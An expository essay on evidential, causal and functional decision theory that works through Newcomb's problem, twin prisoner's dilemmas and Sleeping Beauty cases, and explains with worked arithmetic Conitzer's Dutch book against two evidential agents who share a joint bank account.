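# Evidential decision theory when identical agents share their winnings

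## The three decision theories and the idea of a joint payoff

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. She treats her own choice as evidence, so she counts in an act's favour anything good that the act is a sign of, whether or not she can bring it about. According to its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act that causes the best results in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Philosophers have argued over the two theories since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. The best-known cases concern a person who wants money for herself and faces either a predictor or someone who thinks as she does.

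In a less familiar kind of case, the agents who think alike also share their money, so each cares only about the joint payoff, the total that all of them win or lose. Each sees evidence that the others cannot see and decides alone whether to take a bet. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, described two EDT agents with a joint account who accept a bet that loses them money on average, even though neither can gain at the other's expense.

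### Expected utility, conditional probability and updating

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. In the cases that follow, it is money. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet that wins 4 or loses 6 on the toss of a fair coin has an expected utility of ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1, so an agent who can decline without losing anything should decline.

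The probabilities may depend on what one does. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying will spoil her fun whether she passes her exam or fails, so she had better not study. She overlooks that studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Let passing without fun be worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5 and failing with fun −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

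The 90% and 20% are conditional probabilities. The probability of S given A, written Pr(S | A), is Pr(S and A) / Pr(A), provided that Pr(A) is above zero. In effect, one discards every possibility in which A is false and finds the share of the rest in which S is true.

Updating applies the same operation to something one has observed. Suppose a bag is equally likely to be type X, with three red balls and one blue, or type Y, with one red and three blue. An agent draws a red ball. Before the draw, the probability of "type X and red" was ½ × ¾ = 3/8 and the probability of red was ½, so her probability that the bag is type X should now be (3/8) / (1/2) = ¾. The ½ she began with is her prior probability, which updating replaces with ¾.

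### Where evidence and causation come apart

In the student's case, the conditional probabilities reflect an effect, since studying helps her to pass. But conditional probabilities can also reflect evidence without any effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but does not influence it. If an act can likewise be evidence for something it does not influence, a theory of choice needs a rule for whether that evidence counts.

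Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT as formulas that differ in one place. Let K be a complete description of everything the act cannot cause, such as the past or events in a sealed room elsewhere. Let v(K, A) be the utility one should expect if K is true and one performs act A. Both formulas sum over every possible K.

EDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × v(K, A)

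CDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K) × v(K, A)

The term v(K, A) accounts for the effects of the act by averaging over them. If C stands for the things that the act can influence, then v(K, A) = Σ Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A), where u is the utility of the complete outcome and the sum runs over every possible C. Both theories calculate this term in the same way, but they differ over which probability of K to use when evaluating A. An EDT agent uses the probability she would give K if she learned that she was going to do A, while a CDT agent uses her current probability of K for every act. When the act gives no evidence about K, as in most ordinary decisions, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree.

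Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. If the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, EDT values taking one box at 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000 and taking both at 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000. CDT assigns the million the same probability under either choice, because the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. It therefore always values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.

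### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run. They compare an agent and an accurate model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine 6288 + 1048 having different answers in the two places. Likewise, when an FDT agent imagines reaching a different conclusion, she also imagines a different conclusion everywhere else the same reasoning occurs.

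In Newcomb's problem the predictor has, in effect, run the agent's procedure beforehand, so an FDT agent takes one box. She therefore acts as an EDT agent does, though she gets there by a different route. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the formula for FDT has the same shape as the one for CDT, with an unconditional Pr(K). What changes is the membership of K. For CDT it contains whatever lies beyond the influence of the physical act. For FDT it contains whatever lies beyond the influence of the procedure, and the prediction is no longer in it. (In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the procedure selects a whole policy, a rule that says what to do for each piece of evidence one might receive.)

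A medical case separates FDT from EDT. In it, smoking does not cause cancer, but a single gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 for those who smoke and 0.2 for those who do not, with utilities of 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both, and −10 for cancer without smoking. EDT values smoking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so an EDT agent abstains. CDT uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, which makes smoking better by exactly 1. FDT agrees with CDT here because the gene does not run anyone's decision procedure, and FDT counts a correlation only if the other event depends on the same reasoning as the act. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already knows how strongly she wants to smoke learns nothing more about her genes from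 the act, so EDT would let her smoke too.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two agents who reason identically meet that condition as fully as possible. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each cell below gives the agent's payoff, then her twin's, then the total.

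| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 and 3 (total 6) | 0 and 5 (total 5) |
| Agent defects | 5 and 0 (total 5) | 1 and 1 (total 2) |

Suppose each twin wants money only for herself. In CDT, the other twin's choice is part of K, since nothing that happens in one room can affect the other. If an agent thinks her twin will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q. Both twins reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

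An EDT agent compares her expected payoffs conditional on each act. If she is certain that her twin will match her, she expects 3 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, so she cooperates. More generally, if her twin matches her with probability m whichever act she performs, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m, so she cooperates if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. An FDT agent also compares 3 with 1, because the only possibilities she considers are that the procedure in both rooms outputs "cooperate" and that it outputs "defect".

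The argument for defecting is that it pays more in both columns of the table. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this reasoning in Newcomb's problem with a friend who knows what is in the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever she had seen. With the twins, a friend who had watched the other room would likewise recommend defecting in either case, and it seems strange to reject advice that you know a better-informed friend would give. *Can you control the past?* argues the opposite, using a deterministic agent and her perfect copy, each of whom can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for herself. If the agent follows CDT and is 99% sure that her copy will defect, she values cooperating at 10,000 dollars and defecting at 11,000. But if she does cooperate, she will receive a million, because her copy will do the same. The essay objects that she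 should never have expected 10,000 from cooperating. A defender of CDT can answer that the figure measures what the act contributes against a fixed background and was not meant to forecast what cooperators receive. More arithmetic will not settle the disagreement, which is about which of these a chooser needs to know.

### One purse

Suppose the twins put all their winnings into one account and care only about its balance. Nothing else changes, so the rooms are still sealed and the twins still think alike. Each twin now compares the totals in the table, which are 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does, and 2 if neither does.

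CDT now favours cooperating. If the twin cooperates, the agent's cooperating makes the total 6 instead of 5, and if the twin defects, it makes the total 5 instead of 2. In terms of q, cooperating is worth 5 + q and defecting 2 + 3q, so cooperating is ahead by 3 − 2q, which is always at least 1. The EDT and FDT agents both compare 6 for cooperating with 2 for defecting. If the match between the twins is imperfect, EDT gives 5 + m for cooperating and 5 − 3m for defecting, so it favours cooperating whenever m is above zero. The result is the same with the stakes that Yudkowsky and Soares use for their own twins. Their players get $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation and $1,000 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and her twin nothing. The pooled totals are $2,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,001,000 if one defects and $2,000 if both defect, so all three theories recommend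 cooperating.

So the familiar dispute depended on the twins having separate payoffs. Defecting tempted the CDT agent because it moved money from her twin to her, which can't happen when they share an account. Any problem an EDT agent has with a shared account is therefore different from the one critics have in mind when they object to cooperation between selfish twins.

Twins who pool their winnings still have to coordinate. Suppose that their joint account gains 10 if both choose "left", 4 if both choose "right", and nothing if they differ. A CDT agent who thinks that her twin will go left with probability q values left at 10q and right at 4(1 − q), so she goes right whenever q is below 2/7. If both twins hold such a belief, both go right and the account gains 4 instead of 10. An EDT or FDT agent compares 10 with 4 and goes left. The CDT agents may therefore end up with less money here,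 but only because of what they believe about each other. EDT has its own difficulty when each agent also has private evidence.

### Before and after the evidence

When evidence arrives partway through a problem, we can judge a plan from two standpoints. Brown University's *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes on games with private information, separates the ex ante phase, before any player knows even her own information, from the interim phase, when each player knows only her own. Let w be a complete state of the world, including what everybody observes, let s be a policy, and let E be the evidence that one agent receives. Each sum runs over every possible w.

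Ex ante value of s = Σ Pr(w) × u(s, w)

Interim value of s, given E = Σ Pr(w | E) × u(s, w)

Decision theorists often describe the ex ante standpoint in terms of commitment. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time before she faced the decision. In Newcomb's problem, she would have committed to taking one box. They add that it matters which earlier time is meant. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent who considers the matter at any later date would still plan to take both boxes.

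For one agent with one piece of evidence, the ex ante and interim standpoints fit together neatly. Go back to the bag, and let the agent decide after her draw whether to take a bet that wins 4 if the bag is of type X and loses 6 if it is of type Y. Having seen red, she values the bet at ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 6 = 1.5 and accepts. Having seen blue, she values it at ¼ × 4 − ¾ × 6 = −3.5 and declines. Before the draw she could have compared the four possible policies:

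| Policy | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| Accept on either colour | −1 |
| Accept on red only | 0.75 |
| Accept on blue only | −1.75 |
| Never accept | 0 |

The best of the four policies is the one she follows anyway by updating and then choosing. This would hold with other numbers too, because the ex ante value of a policy is the average of its interim values, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence. For accepting on red only, that average is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.75. Her choice after each piece of evidence affects only the corresponding term, so she maximizes the average by maximizing each term separately.

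The fit is less secure with several people. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes six notions of efficiency, which vary with when people's welfare is assessed and whether their incentives are taken into account. It gives an example of a rule that is efficient given people's incentives, yet that everyone in the economy might vote to reject. But each person in such an economy has their own welfare. The problem might seem to vanish if they all had the same goal and the same prior, so that their beliefs differed only because of what each had seen.

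A result about games with common payoffs supports the supposition. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* (Chu and Halpern, 2018) considers games in which chance selects a state of the world, each player makes her own observation and then acts, and all the players receive the same payoff. Some combination of policies, one for each player, has the highest expected payoff. That combination is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only her own policy. If a change helped one player, it would help all of them, so the original combination would not have been the best.

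The same reasoning carries over to the interim standpoint. Suppose that the group has settled on its best combination of policies, and that one agent, after seeing evidence E, finds a different act that would raise the expected joint payoff by some amount g, with the others' policies as they are. Then the group could have written that act into her policy from the start. The change would have raised the ex ante value of the plan by Pr(E) × g, which is impossible if the plan was already the best. So no agent should ever find in her private evidence a reason to abandon the group's best plan. (The converse does not hold. The two twins who both go right when left pays more are also in equilibrium, since neither can improve matters alone.)

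One step in this argument changes a single agent's act while holding the other agents' policies fixed. A CDT agent deliberates this way, but an EDT agent whose companions think as she does will not, because when she supposes that she departs from the plan, she infers that they probably depart from it too. The proof does not cover this inference, so it does not show that EDT agents will keep to the best plan after they have seen their evidence.

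### Dutch books and Sleeping Beauty

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable when it is offered, that together lose money whatever happens, not just on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* constructs such sets against people whose probabilities break the rules of probability. Suppose that two hypotheses cannot both be true, and that someone gives each of them a probability of 0.4 but gives only 0.6 to "one or the other". At her own prices, she will pay 0.4 for a ticket worth 1 if the first is true and 0.4 for a similar ticket on the second, and she will sell for 0.6 a ticket worth 1 if either is true. She loses 0.2 in every case, because she must pay out on the ticket she sold whatever she collects on the tickets she bought.

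A more contested kind of book spreads the bets over time, and many of these involve the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On Heads they wake her on Monday only. On Tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of having woken before. When she wakes, how probable should she think Heads is? Halfers answer 1/2, because she was bound to wake at least once, so she has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the awakenings follow Heads. Her uncertainty is partly about what day it is, so this is a question of self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, as distinct from what the world is like.

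Conitzer recounts a Dutch book against halfers that the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on Tails. At every awakening he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on Heads. All of these bets look fair to a halfer. But on Heads she pays 15 + 10 and collects 20, and on Tails she pays 15 + 10 + 10 and collects 30, so she loses 5 either way.

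The Dutch book works only if Beauty reasons as a CDT agent when she wakes. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that she will do the same thing at every awakening, because she will be in exactly the same position each time. Accepting therefore means gaining 10 on Heads and losing 20 on Tails. At even odds the expected value is −5, so she declines. In this case, treating her act as evidence about her other acts protects Beauty from a sure loss, and for a time it seemed that halfers could avoid such arguments in general by adopting EDT. Conitzer constructed another Dutch book to show that they cannot, and his joint-account case derives from it.

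A sure loss doesn't always show that the loser was irrational. A bookmaker who already knows how the coin fell can make anyone lose. Hitchcock gave a subtler example against thirders. Beauty pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on Heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for one that returns 30 on Tails, so she spends 35 and gets back 30. But the bookmaker must know that it is Monday to make the second offer, and Beauty does not know this. If she knew that he made that offer only on Mondays, she could infer the day from it, her probability for Tails would drop to 1/2, and she would refuse. A fair test therefore uses a bookmaker who never knows more than Beauty does at the time, such as one who sleeps and wakes when she does.

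Conitzer is more guarded when the losers are a group. Game theory has many examples, the standard one being the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person acts rationally and they all end up with a result they like less than another they could have had. Selfish CDT twins who get 1 each when they could have had 3 each can say that each was looking after herself. Agents who share their winnings can't use that excuse, because they have the same preferences.

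## Two agents with one bank account

Conitzer calls his two agents White and Black. Both go to sleep on Sunday. White can wake only in a white room and Black only in a black room, and an agent whose room does not exist sleeps through the experiment. Two fair coin flips could determine which rooms exist. The first picks the colour of one room, and the second adds a room of the other colour if it lands heads. So the white room alone exists with probability 1/4, the black room alone with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. Both agents know this.

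On Monday both may be awake at the same time, but they are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. An agent who wakes sees the colour of her own room and cannot tell whether the other agent is awake. She then accepts or declines a bet, and the result goes into the joint account. The two are psychological twins, and each wants the account to hold as much as possible. Neither forgets anything. Conitzer derived the case from a story about a single Beauty who wakes in rooms of different colours with her memory erased. He replaced her with two people to show that the problem does not depend on amnesia.

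White wakes if hers is the only room or if both rooms exist, so her probability of waking is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. When she wakes, she assigns probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 to Black being awake too and 1/3 to being alone. Black's probabilities on waking are the same, with the colours exchanged.

### A bet that wins $1 or loses $3

Suppose that each agent who wakes may take a bet that wins $1 if both agents are awake and loses $3 if she is the only one. (These dollar amounts are an invention to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not Conitzer's.)

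If White follows EDT, she asks what she should expect given that she accepts. Black reasons as she does, so if Black is awake, Black will also accept and the account will gain $2. If Black is asleep, only White can bet, and the account will lose $3.

EDT value of accepting = 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = +$0.33

Given that she declines, White expects Black to decline too, which would leave the account balance unchanged. So White accepts. Black faces the same numbers, so she also accepts whenever she wakes.

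On Sunday the same policy looks bad. There is a 1/2 chance that both agents will wake and a 1/2 chance that only one will.

Ex ante value of accepting = 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50

The two agents have four possible plans between them:

| Plan | Only White wakes (1/4) | Both wake (1/2) | Only Black wakes (1/4) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept on waking | −$3 | +$2 | −$3 | −$0.50 |
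| Only White accepts | −$3 | +$1 | 0 | −$0.25 |
| Only Black accepts | 0 | +$1 | −$3 | −$0.25 |
| Neither accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four plans, the best is to decline both bets, and the worst is the one that two EDT agents carry out. If White took it as fixed that Black would decline, she would have no reason to depart from the best plan, since accepting alone would be worth 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3 = −$0.33. But when she supposes that she accepts, she supposes that Black does too, and the extra dollar turns the 33-cent loss into a 33-cent gain.

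White has the odds right. In 400 runs that match the probabilities exactly, White wakes alone in 100, Black wakes alone in 100, and both wake in 200. If they always accept, the account gains $400 in the runs they share and loses $600 in the others, for a net loss of $200, or 50 cents a run. But White wakes in only 300 of the runs, and over those the account gains $400 and loses $300, for a net gain of $100, or 33 cents a run, as she calculated. The same is true of the 300 runs in which Black wakes. Both sets of 300 include the 200 shared runs, and each leaves out the 100 in which the other agent wakes alone and loses $3.

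The result holds for a range of stakes. Suppose each bet wins $1 when both agents are awake and loses L dollars when only one is. An EDT agent accepts if 2/3 × 2 > 1/3 × L, which is true for any L below 4. But always accepting makes money on average only if L is below 2. For any loss between $2 and $4, the agents accept a bet that on Sunday they would have wanted to avoid.

### Making the loss certain

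A policy that loses 50 cents on average still gains the account $2 half the time, so it isn't a Dutch book yet. To make the loss certain, a bookmaker can offer another bet on the joint account on Sunday. This bet wins $2.60 if only one agent wakes and loses $2.20 if both do. Its expected value on Sunday is 1/2 × $2.60 − 1/2 × $2.20 = +$0.20, so the agents take it.

| | Only one wakes | Both wake |
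|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$2.60 | −$2.20 |
| Monday bets | −$3.00 | +$2.00 |
| Total | −$0.40 | −$0.20 |

A bookmaker could do the same with any policy that loses money on average. He starts from a bet that would exactly undo the Monday results, paying the agents $3 if one of them wakes and costing them $2 if both do. On Sunday that bet is worth +$0.50 to them, because the Monday policy is worth −$0.50. He can therefore make the terms somewhat worse and the agents will still want the bet. Here he takes off 40 cents in one case and 20 cents in the other, which leaves the bet worth 20 cents to the agents and guarantees him a profit.

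He has to make this offer before anyone wakes. A waking agent assigns only probability 1/3 to being alone, so for her the same bet is worth 1/3 × $2.60 − 2/3 × $2.20 = −$0.60, and she would refuse it. The book relies on the change in her probabilities between Sunday and Monday. Such a change is normal when evidence arrives, and it doesn't make an agent who bets only for herself exploitable. White and Black are exploitable because, after the change, each also counts on the other's winnings.

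Knowing the bookmaker's plan does not help the agents. Suppose both foresee on Sunday that they will accept the bet on Monday. They still take the Sunday bet, because it reduces their average loss from 50 cents to 30 (they lose either 40 cents or 20). They would prefer to commit to declining on Monday, which would leave them with the Sunday bet's expected profit of 20 cents, but they have no way to do so in this problem.

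### Conitzer's bets

Conitzer's own numbers have the same structure. Each Monday bet gains 9 if both agents are awake and loses 24 if only one is. White values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, but on Sunday the policy of accepting is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. Each agent also takes a bet on Sunday that gains 11 if only one of them wakes and loses 10 if both do. One Sunday bet is worth 0.5 and the pair is worth 1, so an agent accepts whether or not she treats her choice as evidence about the other's.

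| | Only White wakes (1/4) | Both wake (1/2) | Only Black wakes (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's Sunday bet | +11 | −10 | +11 |
| Black's Sunday bet | +11 | −10 | +11 |
| White's Monday bet | −24 | +9 | no bet |
| Black's Monday bet | no bet | +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The account loses exactly 2 in every state. Conitzer could have offered a single Sunday bet of twice the size, but he splits it between the agents to keep them symmetric. If White alone had bet on Sunday, the two would start Monday with different histories, and a critic could suggest they might therefore choose differently.

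A single bookmaker who visited both rooms would know whether both agents were awake, which neither agent knows. To keep the test fair, Conitzer uses two bookmakers who share an account. Each sleeps and wakes at the same times as one of the agents and offers her a bet whenever she wakes. She therefore learns nothing from the offer that she hasn't already learned from the colour of the room, even if everybody knows in advance which bets the bookmakers will offer. The bookmakers still make a profit of 2 every time.

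### Symmetric but different information

The whole effect depends on White's choice being evidence about Black's, although the two, unlike Beauty at her different awakenings, have seen different things.

White and Black have different information when they wake. White can rule out that only Black is awake, and Black can rule out that only White is awake. If they could talk, a message from the other room would prove to each of them that both were awake and that both should accept.

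Their information is also symmetric. Swapping "white" and "black" in the description leaves the problem unchanged. Each lone awakening has a probability of 1/4, each agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to "both" when she wakes, and each faces the same stakes. So if White has a reason to accept, Black has a matching one. The symmetry would fail if, say, the black room were much more likely than the white one to exist alone. Black would then have more reason than White to fear being alone, and White's accepting would be weaker evidence that Black would accept.

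Cooper and colleagues distinguish an exact copy of an agent, which has all the same observations as she does, from a decision-theoretic copy, which acts the same as she does in all relevant situations. White and Black are decision-theoretic copies but not exact copies. They also allow for a copy whose decision has the same structure but whose acts have different labels. Suppose that White accepts by pressing a button on the right and Black accepts by pressing one on the left. White's pressing right would then be evidence that Black presses left, because the correlation is between the roles the acts play in the problem, not between the movements.

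*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay on combining EDT with theories of self-locating belief, describes Conitzer's decision points as differing only in irrelevant information. This is fair as far as the choice is concerned, since the colour gives White no reason to choose differently from Black. But the colour is relevant to what the world is like, because it lets White rule out the state in which Black is alone. Without that, the Sunday and Monday valuations would not have differed.

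In the two-person case, White should expect Black to match her because Conitzer simply specifies that they are psychological twins. He argues for the underlying idea at more length in the one-person version, where the question is whether Beauty's decision in a white room is evidence of what she does in a black one. Suppose we see Kim being kind to a person who happens to be on her left. We should become more confident that she is kind to people on her left. Conitzer says it would be absurd not to become more confident that she is kind to people on her right as well, unless we knew of some relevant difference, such as poor hearing in her right ear. Likewise, Beauty should not expect to decide differently in a room of another colour unless she knows of a reason why the colour would matter.

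One can add such a reason to the story. Conitzer imagines that an examination of Beauty's brain has shown that she makes her white-room decisions with one part of it and her black-room decisions with an entirely separate part. She might then be entitled to treat the two decisions as independent, and the Dutch book would fail. But one can just as well suppose that the examination showed the colour of the room to have no influence at all on the part that decides. To make trouble for EDT, Conitzer needs only one coherent version of the story in which the decisions go together, and he does not need them to go together in every version. This seems right as a point of logic. EDT is meant to be a general theory of rational choice, so a defender can't answer a bad verdict in one case by describing a different case. (Whether White's evidence about Black survives a closer look at how she reaches her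 own decision is a separate question.)

Conitzer remarks that the Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would decide the same way in the other room. With the $1 and $3 bet, suppose White thinks that Black, if awake, will match her choice with probability m, whether she accepts or declines. In the "both" state, if White accepts, she gets her own dollar and expects m dollars from Black. If she declines, she still expects 1 − m dollars from Black.

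Accepting: 2/3 × (1 + m) − 1/3 × 3 = (2m − 1)/3

Declining: 2/3 × (1 − m) = (2 − 2m)/3

Accepting is better if m is above 3/4. When m is 99%, accepting is worth about 33 cents and declining is worth less than 1 cent. With Conitzer's stakes, the threshold is 2/3. White's remaining doubt doesn't protect the account either, because Black has the same small doubt and accepts anyway.

Some later work removes the correlation by definition. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies games in which a player forgets things, and groups the moments she cannot tell apart into information sets. In the paper's version of an EDT equilibrium, a player considering a change at one information set assumes that she would make the same change everywhere in that set and keep her original strategy at all the others. If we treat the white room and the black room as two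 information sets, "never accept" passes this test, because accepting in the white room alone is worth −33 cents. "Always accept" fails it because, given that Black accepts, White expects 67 cents from declining and 33 cents from accepting.

So EDT agents lose money here only if they treat their choice in one information set as evidence about choices in another. The restricted definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it's hard to see how an evidential decision theorist could adopt it as a principle. Under EDT, an agent uses her conditional probabilities, whatever they are. If White thinks that her accepting makes Black more likely to accept, a definition that has her calculate as if she didn't think so departs from EDT, at least for that calculation.

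### Why halfers and thirders agree

Most of the Dutch books in the Sleeping Beauty literature target a particular way of assigning probabilities, and a defender of EDT might hope to blame White's 2/3 for the loss. But halfers and thirders both arrive at 2/3. In a companion paper, Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, stresses that halfing and thirding are methods of calculation and not the particular numbers 1/2 and 1/3. He writes the thirder's method as a formula. Let r be a possible result of the initial coin toss, I the information an agent has on waking, and n(I, r) the number of times she wakes with that information if the result is r. Then, with the sum running over every possible result r′,

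Pr(r | I) = Pr(r) × n(I, r) / Σ Pr(r′) × n(I, r′)

In the original problem the formula gives Tails double weight, but here White wakes at most once. Her count is 1 if she wakes alone, 1 if both agents wake, and 0 if only Black wakes. The thirder's weights are therefore 1/4, 1/2 and 0, which give probabilities of 1/3 for "alone" and 2/3 for "both". The usual halfer ignores the counts, rules out the states that conflict with her evidence, and rescales the remaining 1/4 and 1/2, which gives the same answer.

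One can also reach 2/3 without any theory of self-locating belief. White knew on Sunday that she was White and that she had a 3/4 chance of waking. On Monday she learns that she has woken. She still knows who she is, and she has no second awakening to confuse with this one, so she can update by ordinary conditional probability.

One exception comes from a rule some halfers use, which treats the present awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings in the actual world. If White applies this rule only to her own awakenings, nothing changes, because she has at most one. But if she applies it to everyone's, as though she might have turned out to be either of the people awake, the probabilities change. The chance that a random awakening is in a white room is 1 if White is alone and 1/2 if both agents are awake. The weights for "alone" and "both" become 1/4 × 1 and 1/2 × 1/2, so the two are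 equally likely. White then values the $1 and $3 bet at 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50 and declines.

In the companion paper, Conitzer gives a simpler example of the same difficulty, with a single Beauty and no losing bets. A coin lands on heads, on tails or on its edge, with probability 1/3 each. On Heads, Beauty wakes once, in situation I₁. On Tails, she wakes once, in I₂, which is symmetric with I₁ but distinguishable from it. On Edge, she wakes once in each, with no memory of the other awakening. Each time she wakes, she must choose Left or Right. Left pays 3 on Heads or Tails and nothing on Edge, and Right pays 2 on Edge and nothing otherwise.

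In I₁ the ordinary halfer gives 1/2 to Heads and 1/2 to Edge. If she follows EDT, she values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and Right at 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2, so she chooses Right, and by symmetry she does the same in I₂. Before the toss, always choosing Left was worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, while always choosing Right was worth only 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. Beauty never loses money in this game, but choosing Right reduces her expected winnings before the toss by a third.

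A halfer who uses the random-draw rule avoids this problem, because she gives Heads a probability of 2/3 when she wakes in I₁ and so prefers Left. Conitzer prevents this by adding an awakening on Heads and on Tails, but not on Edge, in a third situation where Beauty has nothing to decide. Every result now leads to two awakenings, one of which is in I₁ if the result is Heads or Edge. When Beauty wakes in I₁, the random-draw rule then gives Heads and Edge a probability of 1/2 each, as the other rules do, and she goes back to choosing Right.

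The same device works for White and Black if we add a third person, who wakes in a grey room whenever only one of the other two wakes and is never offered a bet. Two people are now awake in every possible state. When White wakes in the white room, her evidence supports "alone" and "both" equally, so she keeps the original ratio of 1/4 to 1/2. Her credence in "both" returns to 2/3, and she accepts the bet again. It would be odd if the right decision depended on whether a stranger with no money at stake was awake in another room, so the random-draw rule does little to defend EDT.

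This agreement about the probabilities matters most to halfers who have relied on EDT to protect them from Dutch books. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) still uses EDT to defend the halfer answer against Hitchcock's Dutch book. It rejects CDT as unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem and has Beauty assume that her other self will decide as she does. White makes the same assumption about someone whose information is only symmetric with hers, and it leads her to a sure loss. Becoming a thirder would not help her avoid the loss, because she already has the thirder's probabilities.

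## Why evidential decision theory accepts the bet

When White wakes, her probability of 2/3 for "both" is correct, but she takes a bet that loses money on average because she counts the second waker twice in its favour. The state in which both agents are awake contains two wakers and the other states contain one, so an agent who finds herself awake raises her probability of "both" from 1/2 to 2/3. White then multiplies that probability by $2 instead of $1, because two people will be betting.

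### A general formula

Any problem with this structure has the same effect, and a little algebra shows how large it is. (Conitzer works with particular cases, and the general formula below is not his.)

We describe each state of the world without naming the agents, so that "exactly one agent is awake" is a single state with probability 1/2. For a state w, let P(w) be its prior probability. Let K(w) be the number of deciders, meaning agents who have the same kind of evidence, face the same bet and will all choose alike. Let V(w) be the joint payoff if all the deciders accept. If they all decline, the payoff is zero.

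Ex ante value of accepting = Σ P(w) × V(w)

An agent who finds that she is a decider learns something about w. Suppose there are n agents, each equally likely to be a decider. In state w, the probability that a given agent is a decider is K(w)/n. So she multiplies the prior probability of each state by K(w)/n and rescales the results to add up to 1. The n cancels, so each state's probability is proportional to P(w) × K(w). An EDT agent also expects every other decider to choose as she does, so in each state she counts the whole of V(w).

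Interim EDT value of accepting = Σ P(w) × K(w) × V(w) / Σ P(w) × K(w)

For White and Black, "one awake" has P = 1/2, K = 1 and V = −$3, and "both awake" has P = 1/2, K = 2 and V = +$2. The numerator is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 and the denominator is 1.5, which gives the familiar 33 cents.

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines whether she accepts. The numerator differs from the ex ante value only by the factor K. If K is the same in every state, it cancels and the two values are equal, so they can differ in sign only if the number of deciders varies between states. States with no deciders can't cause this difference, because nobody bets in them and V is zero. The lone agent who drew a ball from a bag didn't have this problem because nobody else could be a decider, so K was 1 whenever her choice mattered and 0 otherwise.

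The interim value is E[KV] / E[K], where E is the average over the prior probabilities. This equals E[V] + Cov(K, V) / E[K], so the second term is the gap between the interim and ex ante values. The covariance is positive if the bet tends to do better in states with more deciders, and negative if it tends to do worse. For the $1 and $3 bet, the covariance is 1.25 and the average number of deciders is 1.5, so the second term adds 83 cents to the ex ante value of −50 cents.

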